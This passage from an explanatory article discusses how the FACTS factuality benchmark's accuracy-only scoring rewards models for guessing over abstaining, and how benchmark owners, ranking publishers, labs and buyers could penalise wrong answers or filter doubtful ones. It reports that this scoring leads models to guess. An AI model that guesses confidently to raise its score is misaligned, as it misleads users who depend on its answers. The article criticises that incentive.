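Benchmark owners could start by rescoring the data they already have, without writing new questions. FACTS records how often each model declines to answer, but its main score is still plain accuracy. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that guessing is the best strategy for that measure. If the memory test took off one point for each wrong answer, GPT-5 mini would rise from 14th to seventh of 15 models.

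Publishers of composite rankings have more influence, because labs quote their numbers. The overall FACTS score averages accuracy on four tests, so a penalty on the memory test alone would have only a quarter of its effect on the overall score. To discourage guessing in general, the publisher would have to penalise errors on all four tests, including those on documents and images, where a fair rule for abstaining is harder to write.

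Labs could report the share of wrong answers and the effort setting alongside accuracy in their launch tables. But each has a reason to wait for its rivals to do so first, because the more cautious model will look worse to readers who check only accuracy. Labs can't easily blame a lack of technique, since most of the researchers behind TruthRL worked at Meta and the work by He and colleagues came partly from ByteDance.

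Buyers can each set their own penalty for wrong answers. In the FACTS search test, Gemini 3 Pro got 84% right and 12% wrong, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 70% right and 8% wrong. Gemini is the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than about 3.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A company that looks up restaurant opening hours and one that checks drug doses could reasonably choose different models from the same results.

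A buyer can also make a model more cautious without waiting for a lab to retrain it. Zhang and colleagues trained models for accuracy and then used a separate filter to withhold doubtful answers. At the same rate of abstention, their method's error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower on average than TruthRL's, and they could adjust the filter's strictness afterwards. The filter uses the model's internal signals, which customers of closed models can't see. Those customers could still ask each question several times and discard inconsistent answers, though they would pay for every attempt.
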